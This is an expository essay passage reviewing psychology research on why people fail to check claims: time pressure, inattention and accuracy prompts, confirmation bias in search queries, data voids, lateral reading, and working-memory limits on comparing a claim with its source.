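People who don't open a source have to rely on a quick impression, often while looking at a phone. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) studied such impressions outside the laboratory. For two weeks, 110 students at the University of Konstanz received three phone notifications a day, each sent when the BBC or the German news service Tagesschau published a story. The students saw the original text, an AI paraphrase or an AI-written false version, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. In a random half of cases, the text disappeared after seven seconds, but students had unlimited time to rate it.

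The time limit raised the average rating of false news by 0.22 points and left the ratings of true news almost unchanged. Discernment fell by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Unlike participants in the laboratory experiment on time pressure, the hurried students also became slightly more inclined to believe what they read.

Haste may not be the only reason, because the students with the time limit also had to judge from memory, while the others could still see the text next to the questions. Shevchenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues that also points to a lack of thought. People in that experiment first judged headlines under time pressure, and their judgments improved when they could reconsider.

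Hurry can lead people to misjudge a claim and also to skip checking it, because their first impression helps them decide whether to check. If a false story seems more plausible after a seven-second glance, the reader's estimate of p falls and checking seems less worthwhile. The students seldom followed up in any case, opening the original for 9% of true stories and 7% of false ones after they had rated each story and learned whether it was true.

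### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

The cost rule assumes that people consider whether a claim might be wrong. According to the inattention account, people on social media often don't. They would rather not spread falsehoods and can often recognise them, but the setting directs their attention to other things, such as how many likes a post will get. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments from March 2020 that tested this account.

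In the first, 853 American adults saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. One group said whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it. A headline's truth had a fairly large effect on the accuracy answers (d = 0.66) but very little on willingness to share (d = 0.12). For false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share than thought the headline accurate. Most of the headlines weren't political, and Republicans and Democrats believed them about equally, which suggests that party loyalty isn't the main distraction from accuracy.

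The second experiment tested a way to direct attention back to accuracy. All 856 new participants rated how likely they would be to share the same headlines, but some first judged the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, supposedly for a pretest. In this group, the difference between the sharing ratings for true and false headlines was 2.8 times as large as among the other participants.

That sounds impressive mainly because the starting point was so low. The difference, measured as d, rose from 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.66 for accuracy judgements in the first experiment. The prompt therefore closed about 15% of the gap between what people shared and what they could recognise as true. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different answer scales. Inattention may explain more of the gap, because people could forget a single question asked at the start within a few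 headlines.

Pennycook and colleagues also describe earlier work on political news, in which prompts improved people's sharing intentions in surveys. In a field experiment, direct messages with the same reminder improved the later posts of Twitter users who tended to share misleading political content.

An independent replication of the COVID-19 experiment found a smaller effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) found no significant effect among their first 701 participants. With 882 more, the effect was statistically significant but small, with a d of 0.14 with the prompt and 0.10 without it. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced intentions to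 share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control groups. The effect therefore seems to be real, but too small to support the idea that people share falsehoods mostly because they forget to consider accuracy.

A prompt also gives people no new information. In the COVID-19 experiment, the prompt's effect on each headline correlated at 0.76 with how accurate other people thought the headline was. Prompted participants became more willing to share headlines that looked true and less willing to share those that looked false. A prompt may stop someone from sharing an obvious hoax, but it would do little to stop them from sharing the false capercaillie figures, which look plausible, and it might even encourage them to. None of these experiments measured whether a prompt leads people to open a source.

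### When not checking is reasonable

Much of this neglect is sensible. Most claims that people meet are true, and many of the false ones will never affect a decision. Wikipedia readers even seem to look at references more often where the need is greater. Piccardi and colleagues found that clicks on references were more common on shorter and lower-quality pages. However, they think these readers were mostly looking for information that the article lacked, so the clicks aren't clear evidence of checking.

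Trust is the usual reason people don't check a claim. In the Ipsos study that Reeves describes, about a third of users felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about a third felt no need if they completely distrusted it. Distrustful users are behaving reasonably if they then ignore the claim, because a claim they won't act on can't harm them. For users who trust the source, whether not clicking is reasonable depends on whether their trust is justified. Reeves notes that many readers are satisfied when an AI answer names a respected publisher, but the publisher's reputation doesn't guarantee that the AI has summarised the article correctly.

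Several findings suggest that people's trust in an AI answer is a poor guide to its reliability. Møller and colleagues cite a large American experiment by Li and Aral in which reference links increased trust in AI search even when the links were wrong or invented. In the six-question experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether it was right or wrong, which made them slightly less accurate overall.

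We can use the cost rule to calculate the effect of such misjudgements. Suppose a user thinks that a chatbot gets 1% of its claims wrong when the true rate is 5%. With h at 70% and L at $20, a check seems worth $0.14 but is really worth $0.70. The user will skip every check and lose an average of $0.32 each time.

A short run of good answers doesn't justify much trust either. The participants whose assistant switched to false answers had first used it for six questions in its normal, accurate mode. Checking all six answers and finding them correct would have taught them little, because an assistant that is wrong 39% of the time still gets six in a row right about once in 20 tries. Ruling out an error rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 correct answers in a row, or about 45 minutes of checking at 46 seconds each, and more if some checks miss errors. That could be worth the time for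 someone who uses the same tool every day on work that matters. The 59 claims would have to be chosen at random, because checking only the suspicious ones doesn't show how often the others are wrong.

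## Searching for evidence

Anyone who looks up a claim has to choose search terms and a result to open. A check can go wrong before the person has read any evidence. The query may return only pages that agree with the claim, or there may be no reliable page on the subject. In the cost rule, a poor search lowers h, the chance that a check reveals an error.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) studied how people look for evidence. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

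Most students guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12 that fitted the guess. The answer was always yes, because these sets are also in increasing order. A student could continue like this forever without learning that the guess was wrong. Trying 2, 4, 7, which doesn't fit the guess, would have exposed the mistake immediately, because the answer would still have been yes.

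Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, many of which conflicted with their own earlier guesses. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted it in just over half of cases. One student, who gave up after 45 minutes, announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. When that failed, she announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, which is the same rule.

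### When it makes sense to test expected cases

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students' habit is often sensible. They call it the positive test strategy, in which people test a rule by looking at cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Such a test can still refute the rule, because the answer may turn out to be no.

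Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 articles are false, and a reader believes that the false ones are those with sensational headlines. There are 50 sensational headlines too, but only 30 of those articles are really false. The reader can test the belief by looking up a sensational article or a sober one:

| | Sensational headline | Sober headline |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 50 | 950 |
| False articles | 30 | 20 |
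| Exceptions to the reader's rule | 20 true articles | 20 false articles |
| Chance that one look-up finds an exception | 40% | 2.1% |

Looking up a sensational article is 19 times as likely to show that the rule is faulty. To see why, write b for the share of articles that are false, W for the chance that a suspected article is actually true, and U for the chance that an unsuspected article is false. If the reader suspects as many articles as are really false, the number wrongly suspected equals the number missed, so

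W × b = U × (1 − b)

and W/U = (1 − b)/b, which is 19 when b is 5%. Positive tests are therefore more likely to expose a faulty rule whenever b is below one half. Klayman and Ha think that this covers most of what people try to predict in practice, such as who will develop a rare disease.

The strategy fails in the 2-4-6 task because every triple that fits the student's guess also fits the true rule, so W is zero. It also fails when the cases it misses are the harmful ones. A reader who looks up only sensational articles will never find the 20 sober articles that are false, and those may be the ones the reader acts on.

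Klayman and Ha also describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues that made the 2-4-6 task much easier. The experimenter called increasing sets DAX and all other sets MED, instead of answering yes or no. Participants tried even fewer cases that they expected to fail, but they now had two rules to find and ran positive tests on both.

A search query is often also a positive test. Someone who thinks that caffeine is unhealthy might search for "caffeine health risks". This test can hardly come out negative, because a search engine ranks pages largely by how well they match the query, and there are plenty of pages about the risks of caffeine whether or not its benefits are greater. As in the 2-4-6 task, the searcher keeps getting confirmation. The DAX experiment suggests that searching for the benefits too would help.

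### How beliefs shape queries

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the narrow search effect, people's beliefs influence their search terms and the results match those terms, so the beliefs change less than they would after a broader search.

People's opinions influence their search terms, but fairly weakly. In one study, 768 people gave their opinions on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The correlation between the lean and the person's opinion ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. When 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to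 confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 when that 8% was excluded. Most people whose search terms lean one way therefore don't seem to intend it.

The choice of search words has a larger effect on what people believe afterwards. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's later opinions differed in the direction of their assigned phrase, with an effect size (d) from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. When people with different phrases about caffeine all saw the same results, their opinions didn't differ, so the phrase itself was not responsible. In another experiment, Dutch students searched for the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose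 the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

ChatGPT's answers had similar effects, with a d of about 0.5 for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. Leung and Urminsky used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the effect size may be different today. Bing's early AI search sometimes reworded a one-sided query before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It didn't do this consistently, and the effect still appeared for caffeine.

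These experiments exaggerate the problem for ordinary searches, because most people don't choose a one-sided phrase. In a more realistic study of 751 participants, some searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words, and the rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each additional point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 additional points of final belief among those who used their own words and 0.55 among those given the balanced query. The balanced query therefore slightly reduced the influence of earlier beliefs. Both groups mostly kept their opinions, which could be reasonable if they already knew something about caffeine.

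### Prompts and broader results

People who notice that their search results are one-sided may not fix the problem by searching again. Leung and Urminsky asked half of 130 participants to do a second search and found no sign that it helped. The correlation between initial and final beliefs was 0.73 in this group and 0.58 after a single search, though with so few people the difference could be chance.

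A more pointed prompt did better. Before searching for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, some participants considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. The two searches left people 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale without this prompt, and 0.87 points apart with it. Leung and Urminsky stress that a gap remained, but roughly halving it is a considerable improvement for one question. However, people who guess that the opposite search would have found something different still haven't seen those pages. The prompt also included the opposite term, which someone searching alone would have to think of.

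A search engine can broaden its results without the searcher having to remember anything. Leung and Urminsky built one that secretly replaced or supplemented the results for a person's own query. In one experiment, 770 people looked up how thinking abilities change with age. Those who received a balanced set of results rated the effect of age at 3.88 on average, against 3.28 for those who received the results for their own terms. A chatbot instructed to give several perspectives had a similar effect, with an average of 3.98 against 3.40 in the comparison group. People found the broader results and answers just as useful and relevant as the narrower ones.

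The broader results clearly changed people's minds, but the experiments don't show that people became more accurate, because there is no single correct rating for caffeine or ageing to compare their answers with. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can add misinformation on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace and aren't useful for simple facts. To check whether feeding pine martens raised the capercaillie's breeding success by 35%, a reader needs Lambin's article rather than a balance of opinions on pine martens.

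People also have to open the opposing pages. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2021), in *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, gave 275 Japanese participants a list of 30 results about genetically modified food, alternating between pages found by searching for "safe" and for "dangerous". Before the search, participants who already thought the food was dangerous watched a video against it, while neutral participants saw both sides. Among those with negative beliefs, people with poor health literacy spent little time on the list and were biased in which pages they opened. People with high health literacy took longer and tried to read different opinions. The participants' existing opinions determined their groups, so the video may not explain differences between the groups. The experiment still suggests that a balanced list is least effective for people with negative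 beliefs and poor health literacy, who need it most. People who do read opposing evidence may discount it, which is a separate bias.

### When searching raises belief in false news

Social media companies, charities and government agencies often advise people to search online when a story looks suspicious. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans. Each day, the researchers automatically picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. Participants usually judged them within two or three days of publication, before most fact-checks would have been published. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

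In the first study, people encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. The other four studies also found increases. The table shows the effect of searching on the share of articles that people rated true, in percentage points. The last column shows the effect on true articles minus the effect on false ones.

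| Study | Comparison | False articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| 3 | As study 2, three to five months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4 | As study 2, only articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | −3.7 |
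| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching made people more likely to believe articles in general, which looks more like a shift in response bias than a loss of sensitivity. Discernment rose in the two studies that compared different people and fell in the three that asked the same people twice, so it is hard to say whether searching improved judgements overall or made them worse. Part of the shift may come from people who had been undecided. In study 2, more of those who had answered "could not determine" moved to "true" than to "false" after searching for information on a false article.

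In study 2, 17.6% of participants who had correctly rejected a false article believed it after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their verdict to false. For these believers, h was therefore about 6%, compared with about 74% when Irons and colleagues supplied the right document.

The instructions may have contributed to the effect. Participants were told to look for evidence from a trusted source and, if that failed, to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". However, Aslett and colleagues found similar effects in another experiment with different wording. People in the comparison groups who searched unprompted were also more likely to believe false articles, although they had chosen when to search.

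Disagreement among the fact-checkers also complicates the findings. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The effect of searching was weaker for articles that more of them agreed were false. When the analysis included only verdicts that one changed vote couldn't overturn, belief still rose, but the increase was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies tested. Some of the "false" articles were probably debatable, so a searcher who found support for one may not have been badly misled.

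### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are subjects or search terms for which the web has little reliable information. A false story often has an angle or a phrase that no mainstream outlet uses. Low-quality sites copy the story from each other, and there may never be a fact-check. Someone who searches for the story then finds several pages that repeat it and may mistake them for independent confirmation.

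In study 5, a browser extension recorded participants' Google searches and the top ten results. The researchers used scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, to identify unreliable sources. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable source, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles was higher among searchers whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites than among people who didn't search (d = 0.29). Searchers who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who didn't search (d = 0.01).

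The wording of the query made a large difference to the results. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because searches returned the original article, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable source, while none of the queries that included "famine" without "engineered" before it did.

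People with lower digital literacy were somewhat more likely to paste the headline or address into their search. This is an especially misleading positive test, because the pages most likely to contain the phrase are those that repeat the story. The mistake is easy to make because copying the exact words seems like the most precise way to look something up.

Data voids fit these findings well, but the evidence for them is correlational. Participants chose their own queries, so those who saw unreliable results may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. In the search group, 62% of the people who started the survey dropped out, against 20% in the comparison group, probably because the search extension was awkward to use. The people who finished were similar in age, education and other measured characteristics.

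Unreliable results also can't fully explain the effect, because even the quarter of searches with the most reliable results left people about as likely to believe a false article as people who hadn't searched. One possible reason is that reliable pages often cover the same events without addressing the false claim. For example, a news report on rising food prices doesn't mention or rule out an engineered famine.

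### When searching reduces false belief

Other experiments have found that searching helps. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) tested whether searching online corrects belief in a widely shared rumour that more than 20% of welfare recipients in Japan are Zainichi Koreans, long-term Korean residents who trace their roots to the colonial period. Government figures put the share at about 1.7%. Participants spent five to ten minutes searching for information about either the rumour or an unrelated claim about online shopping.

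Of the people who had searched about the unrelated claim, 37.9% believed the rumour, compared with 25.6% of those who had looked up the rumour itself. Looking it up reduced belief most among people who disliked South Korea and were therefore most inclined to believe the rumour. In that group, about 50% believed it without a relevant search and 26% with one.

A second experiment with 2,189 people varied the purpose of the search. Belief was 42.6% in the comparison group, about 36% among people given the original instructions, about 33% among those told to look for accurate information, and 28% among those told to look for agreeable information. The last result is surprising because a search for agreeable pages ought to protect a false belief. Participants may not have understood "agreeable" as the researchers intended, and Kobayashi and colleagues say their method of setting people's goals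 needs work.

In both experiments, searching reduced belief in the rumour but also made participants' feelings towards Koreans slightly colder. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this happened because people came across a lot of other hostile material while looking for the answer.

Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, also found an improvement after people searched. In November 2021, they showed about a hundred Swiss adults a misleading video about COVID-19 vaccines and asked them to look into its content online for as long as they liked. Participants spent 17 minutes on average. Fewer than one in ten of the websites they read contained completely false information, and a similar share contained half-truths. Afterwards, participants had more positive attitudes to vaccination and found the video less believable. But there was no comparison group that didn't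 search, so we can't tell how much of this change would have happened anyway. Most participants were already vaccinated.

### Why the experiments disagree

Timing alone doesn't seem to explain why the results differ. Aslett and colleagues mostly tested fresh stories, while the Japanese rumour was already widespread, but their third study used articles that were several months old, and searching still raised belief by 6.6 points. Waiting for fact-checks doesn't seem to be enough, perhaps because many false stories never get one.

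The general topic doesn't explain the difference either. In the American study of June 2020, searching raised belief in false articles about COVID-19. In November 2021, the Swiss participants became more sceptical of a misleading video about COVID-19 vaccines. By then health agencies, newspapers and fact-checkers had been writing about the vaccines for about a year, and a searcher could hardly avoid their pages.

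The results most likely depended on what people could find about the specific claim. The Japanese rumour was a single number that official statistics directly contradict. When Kobayashi and colleagues asked people to name the most informative page they had found, most named a neutral, factual one. Those who preferred pages hostile to Koreans were more likely to start believing the rumour than to stop. The American browser data show the same pattern, although in both cases people had found and chosen the pages themselves.

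Other differences between the experiments could matter too. The Japanese participants had to answer true or false, so nobody could move from "could not determine" to "true". They also judged a single, clearly false claim, whereas fact-checkers disagreed about some of the American articles. To separate these explanations, an experiment could have people check the same claims using a custom search engine that randomly includes or withholds a page with the answer. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that searching works well for old claims with a public record and badly for new claims in unusual words.

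The American studies ended in November 2021, before Google began showing AI summaries above its search results. These summaries could fill a data void by stating that there is no good evidence, or make it worse by repeating the only pages available.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about it before spending time there. Suppose a reader lands on a report from an institute they have never heard of. They open a new tab, search for the institute's name and look for an independent account of who runs and funds it, rather than studying the institute's "About" page. They do this before deciding whether the report is worth reading.

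Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged live websites and searched for information on social and political issues. One task was to compare information about bullying from two online sources (The Stanford Daily, *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*). The historians and students often trusted features that anyone can fake, such as an official appearance. The fact-checkers were the fastest and most accurate group (Stanford News, 2017).

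The historians' results are the most interesting because historians evaluate sources for a living, yet their training evidently didn't transfer to unfamiliar websites. Close reading tells a historian a lot about an archival document but less about a website, because the site's owner controls everything on it. With only ten people in each professional group, the comparison is too small to estimate the difference precisely. It also can't prove that lateral reading caused the difference, since fact-checkers know more about websites and practise this kind of task every day.

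Teaching the method to other people is a better test. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers in an urban district gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Their students improved significantly at judging the credibility of online material, compared with students in matched classes. Statistical significance doesn't measure how large the improvement was or how long it lasted. A school would need to know both before giving up six hours of teaching, and the habit would be of little use to an adult reader if it faded within months.

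Earlier successes with the method relied on teaching in person, but it may also work online. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students learned to evaluate internet sources more critically in an online course they could take in their own time.

The American search experiments tested only brief instructions to look for evidence about an article's main claim, so they are not evidence against such lessons. Aslett and colleagues note that courses in online reasoning teach much more than that. Lateral reading might avoid some data voids. An organisation's name is a better search term than a phrase it has invented, because its critics will use the name too. But a new or obscure site may have no critics yet, and then a search for its name leads only to its own pages and those of its supporters.

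Lateral reading also tests only the source, so it wouldn't expose the false capercaillie figures, which misreport a reliable article.

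## Comparing a claim with its source in working memory

A reader who has found the right article still has to compare the claim with it. Automatic validation may catch a gross error, but the reader can notice that two details conflict only if both are in working memory at once. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about how many details working memory can hold.

### Seven items or four chunks

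Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and immediately repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), seven or eight decimal digits, or five one-syllable words.

Miller first expected the limit to apply to the amount of information, measured in bits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits and a randomly chosen word about 10, so someone who can hold seven digits, or 23 bits, should manage only two or three words. People managed five, which suggests that the number of units matters far more than how much information each contains. Miller called these units chunks, meaning groups of items that a person remembers as one unit because they already know them as one. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA, which is eleven letters to most people but three chunks to anyone who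 recognizes AWOL, NASA and MIA.

People can therefore remember more by building larger chunks. Miller describes how Sidney Smith taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. After five or ten minutes of study, they remembered more binary digits than before, but fewer than expected, apparently because translating one group made them lose part of the next. Smith then practiced until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

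Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller's seven was a rough estimate and that the real limit is three to five chunks. In an ordinary memory test, people silently repeat the list and group items as they go. Someone who recalls seven digits may be holding one group of three and two groups of two. To find the underlying limit, experimenters have to prevent both repetition and grouping.

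One way is to show a number of coloured squares very briefly and then ask whether a particular square has changed colour. Suppose a person remembers k of the N squares and guesses about the rest, saying "changed" with probability g. If H is the share of real changes the person reports and FA is the share of unchanged squares they wrongly report as changed, then

H = k/N + (1 − k/N) × g

FA = (1 − k/N) × g

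Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guessing and leaves

k = N × (H − FA)

Someone who sees eight squares, reports 70% of the changes and raises a false alarm 20% of the time has a k of 4. Young adults often average between 3 and 4 on this test, though some studies have found averages above 5.

Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, examined why some research groups find a limit of about four and others six or seven. The average capacity estimate (k) was higher when people saw the coloured squares for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, presumably because the extra time let them group or rename the colours. In another test, participants learned to press a different key for each of nine features, such as red or square, and then responded to figures that combined several features. The average on this test was one unit higher than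 with the briefly shown squares. Morra and colleagues conclude that both tests measure the same capacity, but that doing the squares task uses up one unit. If they are right, comparing a claim with a source may also take up some capacity, leaving less for the details.

### Remembering different kinds of details

A claim usually contains different kinds of detail, such as a percentage, a group of people and a period. If each kind had its own memory store, a reader could remember many more than four details. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, tested this in four experiments with about 60 people each. Participants saw a set of three items of one kind, such as three colours, and then up to three more sets of other kinds. In the first experiment, a pause separated the sets. Participants then had to pick out the items in order, starting with the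 first set. The table shows how many they remembered on average, after a correction for guessing.

| Items shown | From the first set | From the other sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 3 | 2.60 | – | 2.6 |
| 3, then 1 | 2.44 | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| 3, then 3 | 2.24 | 1.62 | 3.9 |
| 3, then 1, 1 and 1 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 4.1 |
| 3, then 3, 3 and 3 | 1.54 | 3.07 | 4.6 |

People remembered fewer than five of the twelve items in the last row. They remembered 2.6 out of three when they saw only one set, so they should have remembered about ten of the twelve if each kind of item had its own store. Colours, symbols, places and shapes evidently draw on much of the same memory capacity.

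Grouping eased the competition somewhat. People remembered slightly more of the first set when the other three items formed one set than when they were three separate items. They also gained more than one item from later sets for each item they lost from the first. In the experiment without pauses, having fewer sets no longer helped, and people gained much less from the later sets. Recall of the first set fell further when its items were scattered among the others.

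Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan explain these results by proposing that attention has room for about four pointers, each leading to a chunk in a more spacious part of memory. A set of three colours may need only one pointer while a person is waiting to use the colours. To name them individually, the person has to unpack the chunk, and each colour then needs its own pointer. If the details of a claim work the same way, a reader may be able to hold the whole claim as one chunk and run short of room only when comparing it with the source detail by detail.

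Claims are easier to hold in working memory than shapes and colours because meaning connects their details. According to an earlier study that Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan cite, people who hear several unrelated sentences can remember about 80% of the words in each sentence they recall. But the forgotten 20% might include words that matter to a fact-checker, such as "artificial" or "up to".

### Slots, shared resources and interference

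Researchers disagree about why working memory is small. According to the slots account, it has a fixed number of slots, and each holds one chunk. On a shared-resource account, people can spread their attention over any number of items, but they remember each one less precisely as the number grows. According to interference accounts, the limit arises because people confuse the items with one another, especially similar ones.

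The limit of working memory depends heavily on the material, which is hard to explain if memory simply has a fixed number of slots. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) reviews studies in which people could recall about eight digits and six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Uittenhove and Vergauwe tested whether people can retain as many items as they can mentally run through in about a quarter of a second. In older data, searching memory took 33 milliseconds per digit and 73 per nonsense syllable, and people could hold 7.7 digits but only 3.4 syllables. Multiplying the time per item by the number of items held gives roughly 250 milliseconds for both. But a later analysis found that people search digits, letters and words at almost the same speed, even though they can hold more digits than words. Uittenhove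 and Vergauwe found no evidence that a single law relates search speed to capacity across verbal and visual material, though problems with measuring search speed kept them from drawing a firm conclusion.

The experiments with mixed sets suggest that similarity alone does not cause the limit. People remembered 2.24 items from the first set when the second set contained a different kind of item and 2.16 when it contained the same kind, but this difference was not reliable. Similarity did reduce recall of the second set, from 1.62 items to 1.32, so interference is probably part of the explanation.

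The theories predict different mistakes in checking. If a reader runs out of slots, the fifth figure is lost entirely. If attention is spread thinly, the reader may remember the 35% in the capercaillie claim as "thirty-something" and accept the article's 37% as a match. If similar items interfere, the reader may mix up the article's percentages. All three mistakes probably happen, and all should become more common as the reader tries to hold more figures.

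### The right number with the wrong group

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposes that the limit on working memory applies mainly to bindings, the temporary links between an item and its place or partner. In two experiments with 20 students each, participants saw two to eight words, each in its own frame on the screen. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and on most trials participants had to choose from a set of options the word that had been there.

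Participants made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong word they chose was almost always from elsewhere in the list. They remembered which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

Word lists are very different from articles, but the same kind of mistake would be serious for someone checking a claim. After reading about the capercaillie, a person may be sure that the article included both 85% and 37% but forget which figure belongs to the fed areas. A claim that swaps them would then look familiar and correct.

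Readers can also lose track of which document a detail came from. *Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents* describes a "mush model", in which a reader blends the contents of several documents without remembering who said what. A fact-checker who does this can't tell whether a figure came from the source or from the claim being checked.

### How many variables people can relate at once

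Understanding a claim often means relating several details, which is harder than remembering them. Relational complexity is the number of things a person has to relate in a single step. For example, if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, working out that Ann is taller than Carl means relating three people. Most five-year-olds can relate three things, and young adults can relate about four at most, according to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*.

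The figure for adults comes partly from an experiment by Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?* The experiment used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a later version of the task about buying cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for plain ones. That is a two-way interaction. If the difference between chocolate and plain is larger for iced cakes, the interaction is three-way. Nobody can understand the pattern by looking at one variable at a time, because the effect of each variable depends on the others.

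Thirty academics who were used to interpreting interactions between variables looked at graphs of them and completed sentences describing what the graphs showed. The variables were fictitious, so participants couldn't rely on familiar chunks. They were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. Some said things like "I kept losing information", according to the press release *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). The graphs and sentences presumably also became longer and harder to read as variables were added, so working memory may not explain the whole decline.

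People who reach this limit don't always notice. In a release from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving something out, and may then make the wrong decision. Someone checking a claim could, for example, confirm that the percentage is in the source but ignore what it refers to.

### An example with five details

Suppose a news site makes this invented claim:

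> Over two years, hospital nurses on fixed day shifts reported 18% fewer sick days than nurses on rotating shifts.

It contains a quantity (18% fewer sick days), a population (hospital nurses on fixed day shifts), a comparison group (nurses on rotating shifts), a period (two years) and a qualifier ("reported", which tells the reader that nobody checked the hospitals' records). The equally invented source reads:

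> We followed 640 hospital nurses for two years and asked them each month about illness. Nurses on fixed day shifts reported 11% fewer sick days than nurses on rotating shifts and 18% fewer than nurses who worked only at night. The differences were largest among nurses under 40.

The claim has the wrong comparison group. The 18% is for nurses who worked only at night, and the figure for nurses on rotating shifts is 11%.

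A reader who tries to check the claim in one go, with the claim on another page, has to remember its five details. By the end of the source's second sentence, the reader also has to remember two new ones, the 11% and the night nurses. Seven details exceed Cowan's limit of three to five chunks, unless the reader can combine some of them.

The reader can reduce the load by putting the texts side by side, checking one link at a time, or both. For example, checking the link between the 18% and the comparison group involves only three details: "rotating shifts", 18% and 11%.

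| Method | Claim details to remember | Details to relate at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pages, whole claim at once | 5 | 7 |
| Separate pages, one link at a time | 2 | 3 |
| Side by side, whole claim at once | 0 | 7 |
| Side by side, one link at a time | 0 | 3 |

The zeros mean that the reader can always look back at the claim, although they still have to remember a figure while looking from one text to the other. Placing the texts side by side removes most of the memory load but doesn't stop a reader from trying to judge everything together. Checking one link at a time solves that problem, and it also helps when the texts are on separate pages.

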